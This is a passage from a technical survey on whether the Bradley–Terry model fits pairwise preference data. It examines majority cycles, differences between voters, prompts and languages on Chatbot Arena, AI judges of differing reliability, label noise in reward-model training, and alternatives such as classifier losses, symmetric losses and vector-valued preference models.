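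True cycles among the leading models may well exist, but they would be slight. In the earlier estimates, Bradley–Terry win rates were typically off by about 2 percentage points, though dependent votes may account for part of that error. Neighboring models on the November 2026 list differ by only about a third of a point in expected win rate. If the 2-point errors were real and varied randomly from pair to pair, they would often be larger than those gaps, and nearly a quarter of triples of neighboring models would form majority cycles.

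Establishing such a cycle takes many votes. If each of three models beats the next 52% of the time, each pair needs about 1,700 votes before its observed lead would typically pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. Some pairs in the 2024 log, such as the two Llama 3 models, have that many.

There is also no good evidence on whether individual people have cyclic preferences between chatbot answers. Arena's users almost never judge the same prompt twice, so nobody can check whether one person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The PRISM ratings, in which people scored several answers on one screen, can't show a cycle because numerical scores always form an order. A study would need to show the same people all three pairs from a set of three answers, and repeat the comparisons to separate cyclic preferences from careless clicks and changes of mind.

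## Differences between voters and between prompts

Pooling votes from people who want different things can break the product rule and even create a cycle, even when each person follows Bradley–Terry exactly. The same can happen when the best model depends on the prompt. Arena votes show some real differences between topics and languages, but many of the published differences are small enough to be due to chance. Most voters cast only a few votes, so the data can rarely show whether two people disagree or just vote noisily.

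### Pooling groups that each fit

Suppose half of voters have a score gap of 2 (347 Elo points) between A and B and no gap between B and C, while the other half have no gap between A and B and a gap of 2 between B and C.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 88.1% | 50% | 88.1% |
| Second half | 50% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Pooled votes | 69.0% | 69.0% | 88.1% |
| Best Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled votes | 71.2% | 71.2% | 85.9% |

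The product rule predicts from the first two pooled rates that A beats C 83.3% of the time, but the true rate is 88.1%. Both halves have the same win rate for A against C, so pooling doesn't change it. They disagree about the other pairs, and averaging their win rates pulls the pooled rates for those pairs towards 50%. The halves could also be two kinds of prompt, such as coding and poetry.

Bradley–Terry still ranks the three models correctly here, and its errors are only about 2 percentage points. Earlier estimates of the typical error on Arena were about the same size, so this kind of disagreement is one of several possible explanations for the Arena errors.

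A good fit is therefore weak evidence that voters agree. With equal numbers of votes per pair, replacing the Bradley–Terry fit with the exact pooled win rates would lower log loss by 1.4 millinats per vote. Knowing which half each voter belonged to would lower it by a further 60 millinats. Tests of the product rule can detect only the 1.4-millinat difference.

Three equal groups of voters with the rotated orders from the previous section, ABC, BCA and CAB, still produce a cycle when each group follows Bradley–Terry. Suppose neighbors in each order differ in score by 2. The first and third groups choose A over B 88.1% of the time. The second group scores B above A by 4 and chooses A only 1.8% of the time. Across all three groups, A beats B 59.3% of the time, and by symmetry B beats C and C beats A at the same rate.

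This cycle is weak unless voters have strong opinions. If the gap between neighboring items is g, each item beats the next with probability about 1/2 + g³/24 when g is small. The probability is 52.7% for a gap of 1 and only 50.5% for a gap of 0.5 (87 Elo points). It can't exceed two-thirds, however large the gap.

### Majority cycles among random rankings

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, study how often cycles arise when a panel of labelers judges many answers to one prompt. They first prove that, if no pair is tied, scores that put every pair in its majority order exist exactly when there is no majority cycle. They then prove that with at least three labelers and n answers,

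P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A cycle therefore becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. The result rests on these assumptions:

- Every labeler has a strict ranking of all n answers, with no ties and no cycles of their own.
- Labelers draw their rankings independently from the same distribution.
- In the first version of the theorem, all rankings are equally likely. Social choice theorists call this impartial culture.
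- In the second version, each answer has a weight. A labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits however many answers there are.

Cycles become hard to avoid with more answers, mainly because the number of triples grows quickly. Under impartial culture, three labelers form a cycle over three answers 5.6% of the time, and a very large panel does so 8.8% of the time. Ten answers contain 120 triples, so about 7 to 11 of them would be cyclic on average.

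The second version is a surprising argument against reward models, because its population obeys Bradley–Terry. When labelers build their rankings from weights in this way, the chance that answer i ranks above answer j is i's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. The theorem's cycles come from the sampling error of a finite panel. If the weights differ, a large enough panel will put every pair in the order of the weights, and the cycles will disappear. This is consistent with the theorem, because its constants depend on the number of labelers.

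In the first version, cycles persist in panels of any size because all the answers are equally popular, but the majorities become very narrow as the panel grows. With 1,000 labelers, the vote on a pair typically differs from 50% by 1.6 percentage points. Under the theorem, any reversed majority is a failure, however slight. Liu, Long and colleagues conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences, which is true by this strict standard but gives little indication of how much a reward model fails to capture.

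Real voters probably differ from these assumptions in ways that have opposite effects on cycles. Most people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, and such shared judgments make cycles rarer. The limit on the weights is more realistic for close competitors. The top 15 models on Arena's November 2026 list span 34 Elo points, so their weights differ by a factor of at most 1.22. But the theorem leaves out lasting groups of voters with different tastes, which can make cycles deeper and permanent if the groups' rankings are rotations of one another. The number of ties on Arena also suggests that many voters see no difference between some answers, so they don't have a strict ranking.

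### Prompt topics

The natural extension of Bradley–Terry gives each model a score that depends on the prompt. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, use the linear version:

sᵢ(x) = bᵢ + x · βᵢ

Here x lists the features of the prompt, bᵢ is model i's baseline score, and βᵢ gives how much each feature raises or lowers that score. For any one prompt, this is an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

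They fitted ten models from Arena's 2025 release of about 140,000 votes, using ten category tags as features and leaving out ties. They calculated a 95% interval for each model's rank among the ten on prompts with a single tag. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Code | Creativity | Problem solving | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (1–8) | 3 (2–9) |
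| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 9 (6–10) | 1 (1–1) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 2 (1–8) | 10 (6–10) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 10 (10–10) | 8 (1–10) | 8 (2–10) |

The best-guess ranks vary a lot between categories, but most of the intervals are too wide to confirm that the true ranks do. Only two of the 100 intervals in the full results contain a single rank. Grok-4 and Qwen-Max are the only models with two categories whose intervals don't overlap, which is good evidence that their ranks depend on the topic. For each of the other eight models, the intervals are consistent with the same rank in every category.

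Prompts usually carry several tags, so a rank for a prompt with only one tag is partly an extrapolation. Combinations of tags are more realistic, and the same two models specialize there too. Qwen-Max ranked second (1–3) on complex coding prompts but ninth (4–10) on creative prompts, while Grok-4 ranked last on complex coding prompts and first on creative ones.

The evidence on prompt length is weaker. In an older release of about 55,000 votes, the fitted order of five models changed as prompts got longer. But the effect of length did not differ detectably between any two models, and beyond 1,127 tokens the intervals were too wide to rule out any rank for any model.

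Scoring 427 models separately on each of 20 topics would take 8,520 free scores. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) reduces this number by assuming that a few underlying abilities, such as reasoning or coding, determine a model's scores on every topic. With two such abilities, 888 free numbers would be enough. The method produces confidence intervals for quantities such as one model's chance of beating another on a given topic, and it accounts for some pairs meeting far more often than others.

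### Languages

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, grouped Arena votes by the language of the prompt. For each pair of models, they calculated how often two randomly drawn language groups preferred different models. The rate was 42% to 47% for the five most divided pairs, usually because votes on English prompts differed from votes on Chinese, Polish or Russian prompts. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better against Claude Opus 4 Thinking in other languages than in English.

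Chance alone could produce rates this high. If two models are equally good in every language, each is equally likely to win a group's majority, so two groups disagree about half the time. These are also the five most extreme pairs out of a large number.

A better test uses votes that the fit has not seen. Khalaf and colleagues looked for the mix of models with the highest win rate in its worst-served language group. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone was the best choice across all votes, but the best mix for the worst-served group also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On a held-out fifth of the votes, mixes of this kind raised the win rate in the worst-served group and slightly lowered it in the best-served group, so at least some of the differences between languages are stable.

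Moondra and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that language divides Arena's voters into groups that agree among themselves but disagree with each other. They used 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages. Several of their figures have simpler explanations.

They report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that each can be matched with an opposite vote on the same pair of models. If the better model wins a share p of the votes on a pair, the share that cancels is 2(1 − p). This is 72% when p is 64%, the win rate for a gap of 100 Elo points, so a single population of noisy voters would produce the same cancellation.

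Moondra and colleagues also fitted separate rankings to hundreds of groups of votes defined by language and task, and these rankings assigned higher probabilities to the actual winners than the global ranking did. But they tested each ranking on the same votes used to fit it, and some groups had as few as 50 votes for up to 52 models. A model that won its only vote in a group gets a huge score, so the ranking assigns that win a probability close to 1. Such scores also inflate the spread of scores in small groups. Random groups of votes had a smaller spread, but this supports a real effect of language only if the random groups were equally small.

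Their main result is that five rankings together cover over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. A vote counts as covered if any of the five gives the winner a high enough probability. By this measure, a ranking with very wide gaps and its reverse would together cover every vote between two models, whichever model voters preferred.

They put the top model's chance against the 50th, 50 Elo points below it, at 53%. On Arena's scale it is 57%.

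These studies don't establish how much prompt-dependent scores improve predictions. Avelar Menendez and colleagues aimed for valid intervals rather than accuracy, and Moondra and colleagues measured their gains on the same votes they used to build the rankings.

### Age, ethnicity and politics

Arena doesn't record who its voters are. Prolific, a company that supplies research participants, recruited people from known groups for its HUMAINE project. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the project's 119,890 judgments from 23,404 people in the US and UK, who compared 28 models on five criteria. Each participant chose a topic, chatted with two models at once for at least three turns, and then picked a winner or a tie.

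One statistical model extends Davidson's tie model. An AI model's score for a given participant is its common score plus adjustments for that person's age group, ethnicity and politics. The fit pulls these adjustments towards zero unless the votes support them. Because it uses all the votes together, it can attribute a preference to age rather than politics when the two overlap.

On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. In the US, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among people aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

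Petrova and colleagues do not compare these shifts with those between random groups of the same size. Many of the lower-ranked models are too close to separate, so their ranks would move somewhat by chance. But part of the age effect is probably real. There are fewer age groups than ethnic or political ones, so each has more votes and should have less noise, yet the shifts by age are about twice as large.

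Age also affected ties, which rose from 9.7% of overall verdicts in the youngest group to 12.5% in the oldest. A single tie parameter therefore does not suit all voters, just as it does not suit all pairs of models.

### AI judges of differing reliability

Differences between AI judges are easier to measure than differences between people, because every judge can compare the same answers. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each judge k a multiplier γₖ:

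ln [ P(judge k picks i) / P(judge k picks j) ] = γₖ (sᵢ − sⱼ)

A judge with a γ near zero chooses almost at random, and one with a high γ reliably detects small differences. Doubling every γ and halving every score doesn't change any prediction, so the scale is set by requiring the logarithms of the γ's to sum to zero.

Xu, Tan and colleagues argue that treating all judges as equal biases the ranking. Under their model, it biases the scores but not the order, provided every pair gets the same mix of judges. Suppose half the verdicts come from a judge with γ = 0.5 and half from one with γ = 2. A true gap of 1 then appears as 1.11, and a gap of 3 as 2.28. The pooled win rate no longer follows the logistic curve that Bradley–Terry assumes, but it still rises with the gap, so ordinary Bradley–Terry gets the order right with enough verdicts.

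In simulations with 500 artificial datasets per setting, the 95% confidence intervals from ordinary Bradley–Terry contained the true scores less often as the number of verdicts grew, because the intervals narrowed around distorted values. The intervals from the judge-aware model continued to contain the true scores close to 95% of the time.

On real data, Xu, Tan and colleagues claim that their model also gives narrower intervals:

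| Dataset | Average width, equal judges | Average width, judge-aware | Claimed reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dataset, 45 models and 18 judges | 0.211 | 0.185 | 13.5% |
| Chatbot Arena answers, 20 models and 10 judges | 0.278 | 0.264 | 5.4% |

Calculated from the reported widths, the first reduction is 12.3%. More importantly, the two fits use different units. On the Arena answers, the scores span 1.93 when all judges count equally and 1.31 in the judge-aware fit. The average interval is 14% of the span with equal weighting and 20% in the judge-aware fit, so the judge-aware interval is wider relative to the differences between scores.

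The ranking did improve on the Arena answers, where its rank correlation with a ranking from human votes rose from 0.970 to 0.996. Xu, Tan and colleagues also point out that GPT-4 moved from third place to first, but it led Claude v1 by only 0.003, and each score had a margin of error of about 0.21.

Without reference answers, a high γ shows only that a judge agrees decisively with the fitted scores, which come from the panel itself. If most judges prefer long answers, a judge that strongly prefers them will look reliable.

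### What a few votes per person cannot show

Very different populations can produce identical pairwise votes. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of people rank them in that order and 40% in reverse. The other has ten equal groups whose rankings vary but all put a, b or c first. In both populations, every pair splits 60 to 40 and Bradley–Terry ranks the models from a to f.

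In the first population, the top three models are the three that 40% of people like least, while in the second they include everyone's favorite. The votes would also be the same if everyone agreed on the order but misjudged 40% of comparisons, no matter how far apart the models were. Collecting more votes of the same kind can't show which explanation is correct.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose that a leaderboard's top k should not exclude any model that more than 1/k of voters prefer to all k. They tested this standard on simulated voters clustered around rankings for the 20 largest prompt categories in Arena's 2025 release. The Bradley–Terry ranking failed for the top four and top five when voters stayed close to their cluster's ranking, but passed in every case when they varied widely. Real voters may not form such clusters, so this shows only that the problem is possible. The paper's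 alternative rankings always passed, but the method has to choose which models each voter compares, and it needs more comparisons per voter as k grows. Early Chatbot Arena voters cast an average of only 2.7 votes each.

Asking people to vote twice on the same pair would reveal differences between voters that cannot be detected from single votes. In the first example of this section, two votes on A against B agree 57.3% of the time when they come from different people and 64.5% when they come from the same person, because each person keeps the same preference. If everyone had the same 69% chance of choosing A, both figures would be 57.3%. About 190 people voting twice would be enough to detect a difference that large, provided they judged afresh the second time.

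Arena has almost no repeated judgments of the same answers, so it is hard to tell whether a person who always chooses the same model likes its style or only asks about subjects it handles well. It is also hard to tell whether a model does badly on Polish prompts because it writes poor Polish or because Polish speakers want something different. Separating the effects of taste, prompt and noise would require several people to judge the same answers, and some of them to judge those answers again.

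An analyst could use the voter identifiers and prompt tags in the 2024 log to test whether frequent voters keep favoring the same models within one kind of prompt. The check would be partial, because differences between prompts of the same kind would still look like differences in voters' taste.

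## Noise models in the data that trains reward models

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, but the training data can rarely show whether annotators follow it. The formula's product rule relates the preference odds among three answers to the same prompt, and most reward-model data has only one judgment per pair, which is too little to estimate those odds. Researchers have therefore mostly compared rival noise models by whether the trained reward model picks better answers, not by whether they describe the noise correctly. Some rivals produce reward models that pick better answers, though apparently not because they describe the noise better. The one direct check of the formula's scale was inconclusive.

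### Why single judgments cannot test the formula

Reward-model data is much sparser than Arena's log. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that N answers often have only N/2 comparisons, because each answer appears once, while estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

If every answer had its own free score, anyone could fit such data perfectly by scoring each winner far above the answer it beat, so no set of votes could be evidence against the formula.

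Prompts with several answers are more useful. If annotators compare every pair of a prompt's k answers, there are k(k − 1)/2 win rates but only k − 1 independent score gaps, which leaves (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 conditions to check: none for two answers, one for three and ten for six. Checking a condition also takes repeated votes. In an earlier example, A beat C 65% of the time instead of the 77.8% that the product rule requires. A failure of that size would need about 130 votes on each of the three pairs to reach two standard errors.

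Because preference data is sparse, reward models use one network to score every answer from its text. Sun and colleagues prove that the differences between the network's scores converge to the true differences as comparisons accumulate, provided that annotators follow the formula and the true reward varies smoothly with the text's embedding. But the network makes the formula harder to test. If the favorite wins only 70% of held-out pairs with a predicted win rate of 80%, the link curve may be wrong, or the network may have overfitted its training pairs.

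Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that the scores measure quality because, as Xing points out, a consistent preference for familiar formats or concise answers becomes part of each score.

### Data that allow a test

Bakshi and colleagues describe three human datasets with more structure than usual:

- OpenAI's summarization comparisons, which Stiennon and colleagues released in 2020, include 177,467 usable comparisons on 21,462 posts. That is about eight per post, so a summary can appear in several. Labelers also stated how confident they were.
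- MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons. Two crowdworkers and two experts rated each one on a five-point scale.
- PRISM has 7,990 opening turns with at least two rated answers. The ratings, on a slider from 1 to 100, show strength of preference but can't reveal a cycle.

*WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, gives unusually complete figures on agreement between annotators. Seven annotators cast 2,696 votes on 750 pairs of videos from six generators. On average, two annotators agreed on 66.9% of the pairs they both judged. One annotator judged all 750 pairs twice and gave the same verdict on 89.7%.

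These figures imply a limit on how well any reward model could predict such votes. If a share p of annotators prefers the first video in a pair, two random annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². With average agreement of 66.9%, even a model that always picked the majority's favorite would match a single vote only 67% to 79% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. The much higher self-agreement suggests that much of the disagreement comes from differences between people rather than careless clicking, although one annotator may be unusually consistent or may remember earlier votes.

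More pairwise votes wouldn't fully explain such disagreement. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that distinguishing hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more answers.

### What the logistic loss does with imperfect labels

The standard training loss is the log loss of the Bradley–Terry formula, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows. For one labeled pair it is

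loss = ln(1 + exp(−g))

where g is the winner's score minus the loser's. Minimizing the average loss moves the predicted win rates towards the observed ones, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. When several people judge a pair, the label can be the share who chose each answer.

When a pair of responses has only one judgment, the observed win rate is always 0% or 100%. The Bradley–Terry loss then keeps falling as the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses grows, from 0.127 at a gap of 2 to 0.007 at a gap of 5, and no finite gap minimizes it. The same happens when several annotators are unanimous. The gap stays finite because the network can't fit every pair separately or because the developer stops training early.

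Very large gaps matter because training a chatbot usually depends on their size. Developers typically reward high-scoring answers and penalize the chatbot for drifting from its starting point. At the best trade-off, the odds of producing one answer over another change by a factor of

exp(reward gap / strength of the penalty)

As the gap grows without limit, the probability of the losing answer approaches zero, however strong the penalty is. According to Sun and colleagues, Azar and colleagues pointed out that this can make direct preference optimization overfit when preferences are deterministic.

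Wrong labels have the opposite effect, narrowing the gap between scores. A label that agrees with the current scores widens their gap, g, in proportion to 1/(1 + exp(g)), and a label that disagrees narrows it in proportion to 1/(1 + exp(−g)). At a gap of 5 these values are 0.007 and 0.993, so one wrong label cancels 148 right ones. Labels flipped at random act like the random clicks in the earlier lapse-rate formula, shrinking wide gaps most but keeping the responses in the same order. With 10% of labels flipped, a true gap of 0.5 shrinks by 21% and a true gap of 4 by 49%.

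Even heavy noise doesn't distort the gaps in this way if it follows Bradley–Terry. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise, which flipped 33.6% of the labels. That is roughly the error rate to expect when score gaps have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. The predicted scaling trend kept its shape but fitted the results slightly less closely, and the paper suggests that noisy labels require more comparisons before the trend emerges clearly.

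If a reward model's scores are all off by the same factor, the error does no harm when the developer only uses the model to pick the best of several answers. In training with a penalty, the error has the same effect as changing the penalty's strength. A factor that varies is harder to correct. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) gives each annotator a multiplier θ on the score gap, like the multipliers for AI judges in the previous section. People seem to differ in this way, since Xing found in the tilted-bar experiment described earlier that the steepness of their choice curves varied sixfold.

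If careless annotators label most of the coding prompts, for example, the reward gaps between coding answers are too small, so a chatbot trained on those rewards is rewarded less for improving at coding. Each label also carries less information. In Xing's analysis, the number of labels needed to tell which of two answers is better grows as 1/(θ²g²), so halving θ quadruples it.

### Classification instead of comparison

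Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate win probabilities if it ranks answers correctly. This holds for picking the best of several answers, but not for training with a penalty, where the size of the gap between the answers' scores matters.

Their alternative is an ordinary classifier. It ignores which answers met and treats every answer as a separate example, labeled 1 if it won and 0 if it lost. The classifier's log-odds of winning then serve as the score. If the winner gets score a and the loser b, the two losses add up to

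ln(1 + exp(−a)) + ln(1 + exp(b)) = ln(1 + exp(−a) + exp(b) + exp(−(a − b)))

The Bradley–Terry loss is the classification loss without the two middle terms, so it is always smaller. Lowering the classification loss therefore also lowers an upper bound on the Bradley–Terry loss.

However, the gap between scores means something different in the two models. If A and B are compared only with each other and A wins 80% of the time, Bradley–Terry gives a gap of ln 4 = 1.39. The classifier gives A a score of 1.39 and B a score of −1.39, so its gap is twice as large.

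Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs with six base models, on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. An existing reward model labeled the preferences in place of annotators. Its labels were wrong between 5% and 38% of the time, depending on the setting. Each newly trained reward model then picked the best of 500 answers, and the existing model scored that answer.

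The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and their performance fell less as the error rate rose. With the error setting fixed, the classifiers did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

The simulated annotators followed Bradley–Terry exactly, so their chance of labeling a pair correctly was a logistic function of the true score gap. The classifiers' win over Bradley–Terry therefore isn't evidence that real annotators depart from it. With limited data, a method with a less accurate noise model can still learn a better ranking, so a better reward model doesn't by itself show that its noise model is more accurate.

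In the same experiments, comparing answers to different prompts improved results. Two answers from one model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so annotators make many mistakes when comparing them. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. The gains were largest when the answers to a single prompt were similar.

Cross-prompt comparisons would also make the formula easier to test, because they link pairs that otherwise have no answers in common, creating loops that can be used to check the product rule. However, the reward model that stands in for human annotators can score any answer on one scale, while a person would have to decide whether a good poem is better than a good tax calculation. People may disagree about that far more than a simulated annotator does.

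### Other curves, grades and margins

Sun and colleagues also give the probit version but don't test it in their experiments. Replacing the curve is a weak test on this kind of data, because any increasing curve can match any win rate between 0% and 100% for a single pair if the score gap is adjusted.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes a family of probabilistic reward models and proves that Bradley–Terry is a special case. The family is therefore more flexible than Bradley–Terry, but the proof doesn't show that annotators' votes require that flexibility.

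Graded judgments provide information that a single win or loss does not. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) describes a generalized Bradley–Terry model for grades c between −1 (much worse) and 1 (much better):

P(grade c) is proportional to f(c) · exp(c · g)

Here g is the score gap and f(c) describes how common each grade is when two answers are equally good. If the only possible grades are −1 and 1 and f weights them equally, the model is Bradley–Terry with its scale doubled. If all grades are equally common for equal answers, an average grade of 0.2 corresponds to a gap of about 0.6. A mild preference therefore gives a finite gap, even with only one annotator. The model also predicts how much several annotators' grades should vary around their average, and a version for MultiPref's five-point ratings could test this prediction.

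Another approach is to add a margin m to the loss. In its basic form, this replaces g with g − m, so the loss becomes small only when the winner leads by more than m. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025), a paper on role-playing dialogue, argues that standard training is sensitive to noisy, subjective labels and doesn't capture how far apart two answers are.

As a noise model, a fixed margin m is equivalent to Rao and Kupper's tie model with tie threshold m. Both give the same probability of a win, 1/(1 + exp(−(g − m))), where g is the reward gap. Training with a fixed margin on data without ties therefore assumes that annotators could have declared a tie on every pair and never did.

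### Losses that tolerate flipped labels

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) treats reward modeling as binary classification, which allows other losses to replace the logistic one. A loss L is symmetric if L(g) + L(−g) is the same constant C for every gap. If a share ε of labels is flipped at random, the average loss becomes

(1 − ε) L(g) + ε L(−g) = (1 − 2ε) L(g) + εC

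With the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(g)), the scores that minimize the loss on clean labels also minimize it on noisy ones, as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. This isn't true of the logistic loss. The table compares how strongly a single label affects the gap g under each loss.

| Current gap | Logistic, label agrees | Logistic, label disagrees | Sigmoid, either label |
|---|---|---|---|
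| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

Under the sigmoid loss, a wrong label on a lopsided pair has almost no effect, but the size of the gap between the two answers' scores loses its meaning. If 51% of annotators prefer one answer and 49% the other, votes for either answer push equally hard in opposite directions at any given gap. The majority therefore always wins, and the best gap is infinite, just as it is for a pair with a 99% favorite. Symmetric losses like this one suit a developer who needs only the order of the answers, but a developer who trains a chatbot with a penalty would lose the distinction between a slight preference and a strong one.

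A smaller change is to let the scale vary between batches of training data. Bakshi and colleagues cite β-DPO (Wu and colleagues, 2024) as a method of this kind, which sets a separate temperature for each batch in direct preference optimization. But a batch usually mixes easy and hard prompts, and careful and careless annotators, so one temperature per batch can't account for differences among the pairs inside it.

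### A vector for each answer

All of these losses keep one score per answer, so they can't represent a cycle. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the score with a vector. Their general preference model works as follows:

1. A language model reads the prompt and one answer. An added layer turns its final internal state into a vector with an even number of entries, grouped in twos, and scales the vector to length 1.
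2. A second layer looks only at the prompt and produces a weight of at least zero for each group of two entries, so that different aspects of an answer can matter for different prompts.
3. For answers i and j, each group contributes aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ, where a and b are its two entries. The weighted sum of these contributions gives the log-odds that i beats j, up to a fixed scale.

The product in the third step is skew-symmetric, so swapping i and j only reverses its sign. The probabilities of the two possible results therefore add up to 1, and the order of the answers can't affect the prediction. If every answer has b = 1, the product is aᵢ − aⱼ and the model becomes Bradley–Terry. Tang and colleagues used the same expression as a feature in their Arena test.

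Two entries are enough for a three-way cycle. A vector of length 1 with two entries is a point on a circle, and the product for two answers is the sine of the angle from the first to the second. Suppose A is at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°. The sine of 120° is 0.87, so with a weight of 1, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. A larger weight raises all three percentages. If the answers are close together on the circle, the sine is nearly proportional to the angle, and the model behaves almost like Bradley–Terry.

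With enough entries, the model can represent any table of win rates, so a good fit to its training data is weak evidence about whether the preferences contain cycles. It also takes little compute to use, since scoring K answers takes K passes through the language model, whereas a model that processes two answers at a time needs a pass for every pair.

The idea comes from the blade-chest model, which Chen and Joachims introduced in 2016 for players in games and sports. Each player has a "blade" vector for attack and a "chest" vector for defense. The log-odds that A beats B are

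blade(A) · chest(B) − blade(B) · chest(A)

A second version uses distances, so that A is more likely to win when A's blade is close to B's chest and B's blade is far from A's chest. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that stacking a player's blade and chest into one vector turns the first version into a skew-symmetric product. Its model learns the matrix in that product from the data and adds a term for each player's general strength. Zhang and colleagues mainly add a way to compute the vectors from text, so their model can predict preferences between answers that no annotator has compared.

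Cycles can be hard to detect from prediction accuracy. In a small example from Duan and colleagues, a model without cycles predicts the wrong favorite in two of eight matchups. Its accuracy is 64.6%, compared with 66.7% for a model that predicts all eight favorites correctly. The gap is small because the two matchups make up only 6 of the 96 games.

### Results of the general preference model

Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark in which the reward model picks the better of two answers. The table gives the percentage correct, with the vector size that scored highest on average for each base model.

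| Base model | Reward model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Bradley–Terry | 67.3 | 63.4 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| Gemma 2B | Vector, 6 entries | 79.6 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 88.6 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bradley–Terry | 88.6 | 85.8 | 91.5 | 96.5 | 90.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Vector, 8 entries | 93.6 | 87.5 | 91.1 | 95.4 | 91.9 |

The gain is large for the small model but only 1.3 points for the larger one, and the larger model's safety and reasoning scores fell slightly. Choosing the vector size by its benchmark score also slightly inflates the new model's results, though with Gemma every size from 2 to 8 beat Bradley–Terry by at least 5 points.

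Cycles can't explain these gains directly. Each RewardBench item has one preferred answer and one rejected answer, so a reward model that gives each answer a single score could get every item right. The vector model may learn better from the same pairs, perhaps because it has more outputs or because its training loss multiplies the predicted log-odds by ten.

To test the models directly on cyclic preferences, Zhang and colleagues built four datasets of 216 to 363 items from UltraFeedback, which has separate ratings of each answer for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three answers to one prompt that form a cycle when the criterion changes from pair to pair. For example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. The vector model, built on Gemma 2B, predicted 100% of the preferences in each dataset, while Bradley–Terry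 predicted 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%.

Zhang and colleagues compare Bradley–Terry's four results to random guessing, but three of them are close to the best the model could do. When preferences among three answers form a cycle, any ranking gets at most two of the three pairs right, or 66.7%.

The experiment shows that the vector model can represent cycles, but not how common they are, because Zhang and colleagues kept only triples of answers that formed a cycle and changed the criterion between comparisons to produce them. An annotator who weighs honesty and helpfulness the same way in every comparison could rank the same three answers without a cycle.

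Results for chatbots trained with the two kinds of reward model are mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with each kind, using two training methods and two sizes of reward model, for three rounds each. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, win rates were higher with the vector model than with Bradley–Terry in all 12 comparisons, but answers were also longer. After a correction for length, the vector model was ahead in only 2. In the last round with the larger reward model and Zhang and colleagues' own training method, answers averaged 3,249 tokens with the vector model and 1,969 with Bradley–Terry. The vector model's raw win rate was 3.0 points higher, and its length-corrected rate was 1.4 points lower.

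They suggest that the vector model may better capture the value of comprehensive answers, but the judge's preference for long answers is a simpler explanation. When they adjusted the training method for length, the corrected win rates were almost identical, at 45.55% for the vector model and 45.51% for Bradley–Terry.

The general preference model was one of the flexible models that gained almost nothing on held-out Arena votes. Bakshi and colleagues fitted it with one vector per chatbot, so it could only represent cycles between chatbots. Cycles between individual answers might average out over many prompts, so Arena's votes can't rule them out.

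### A direct check of the scale

Votes between two versions of one chatbot favor the higher-scored version more often than the scores predict, so the same may be true of votes between two answers from one chatbot. Reward-model data often mixes such pairs with pairs of answers from different sources. If annotators agree more often on the same-chatbot pairs than on other pairs with the same difference in quality, a reward model that assumes one noise level for all pairs will overestimate the quality differences between answers from one chatbot.

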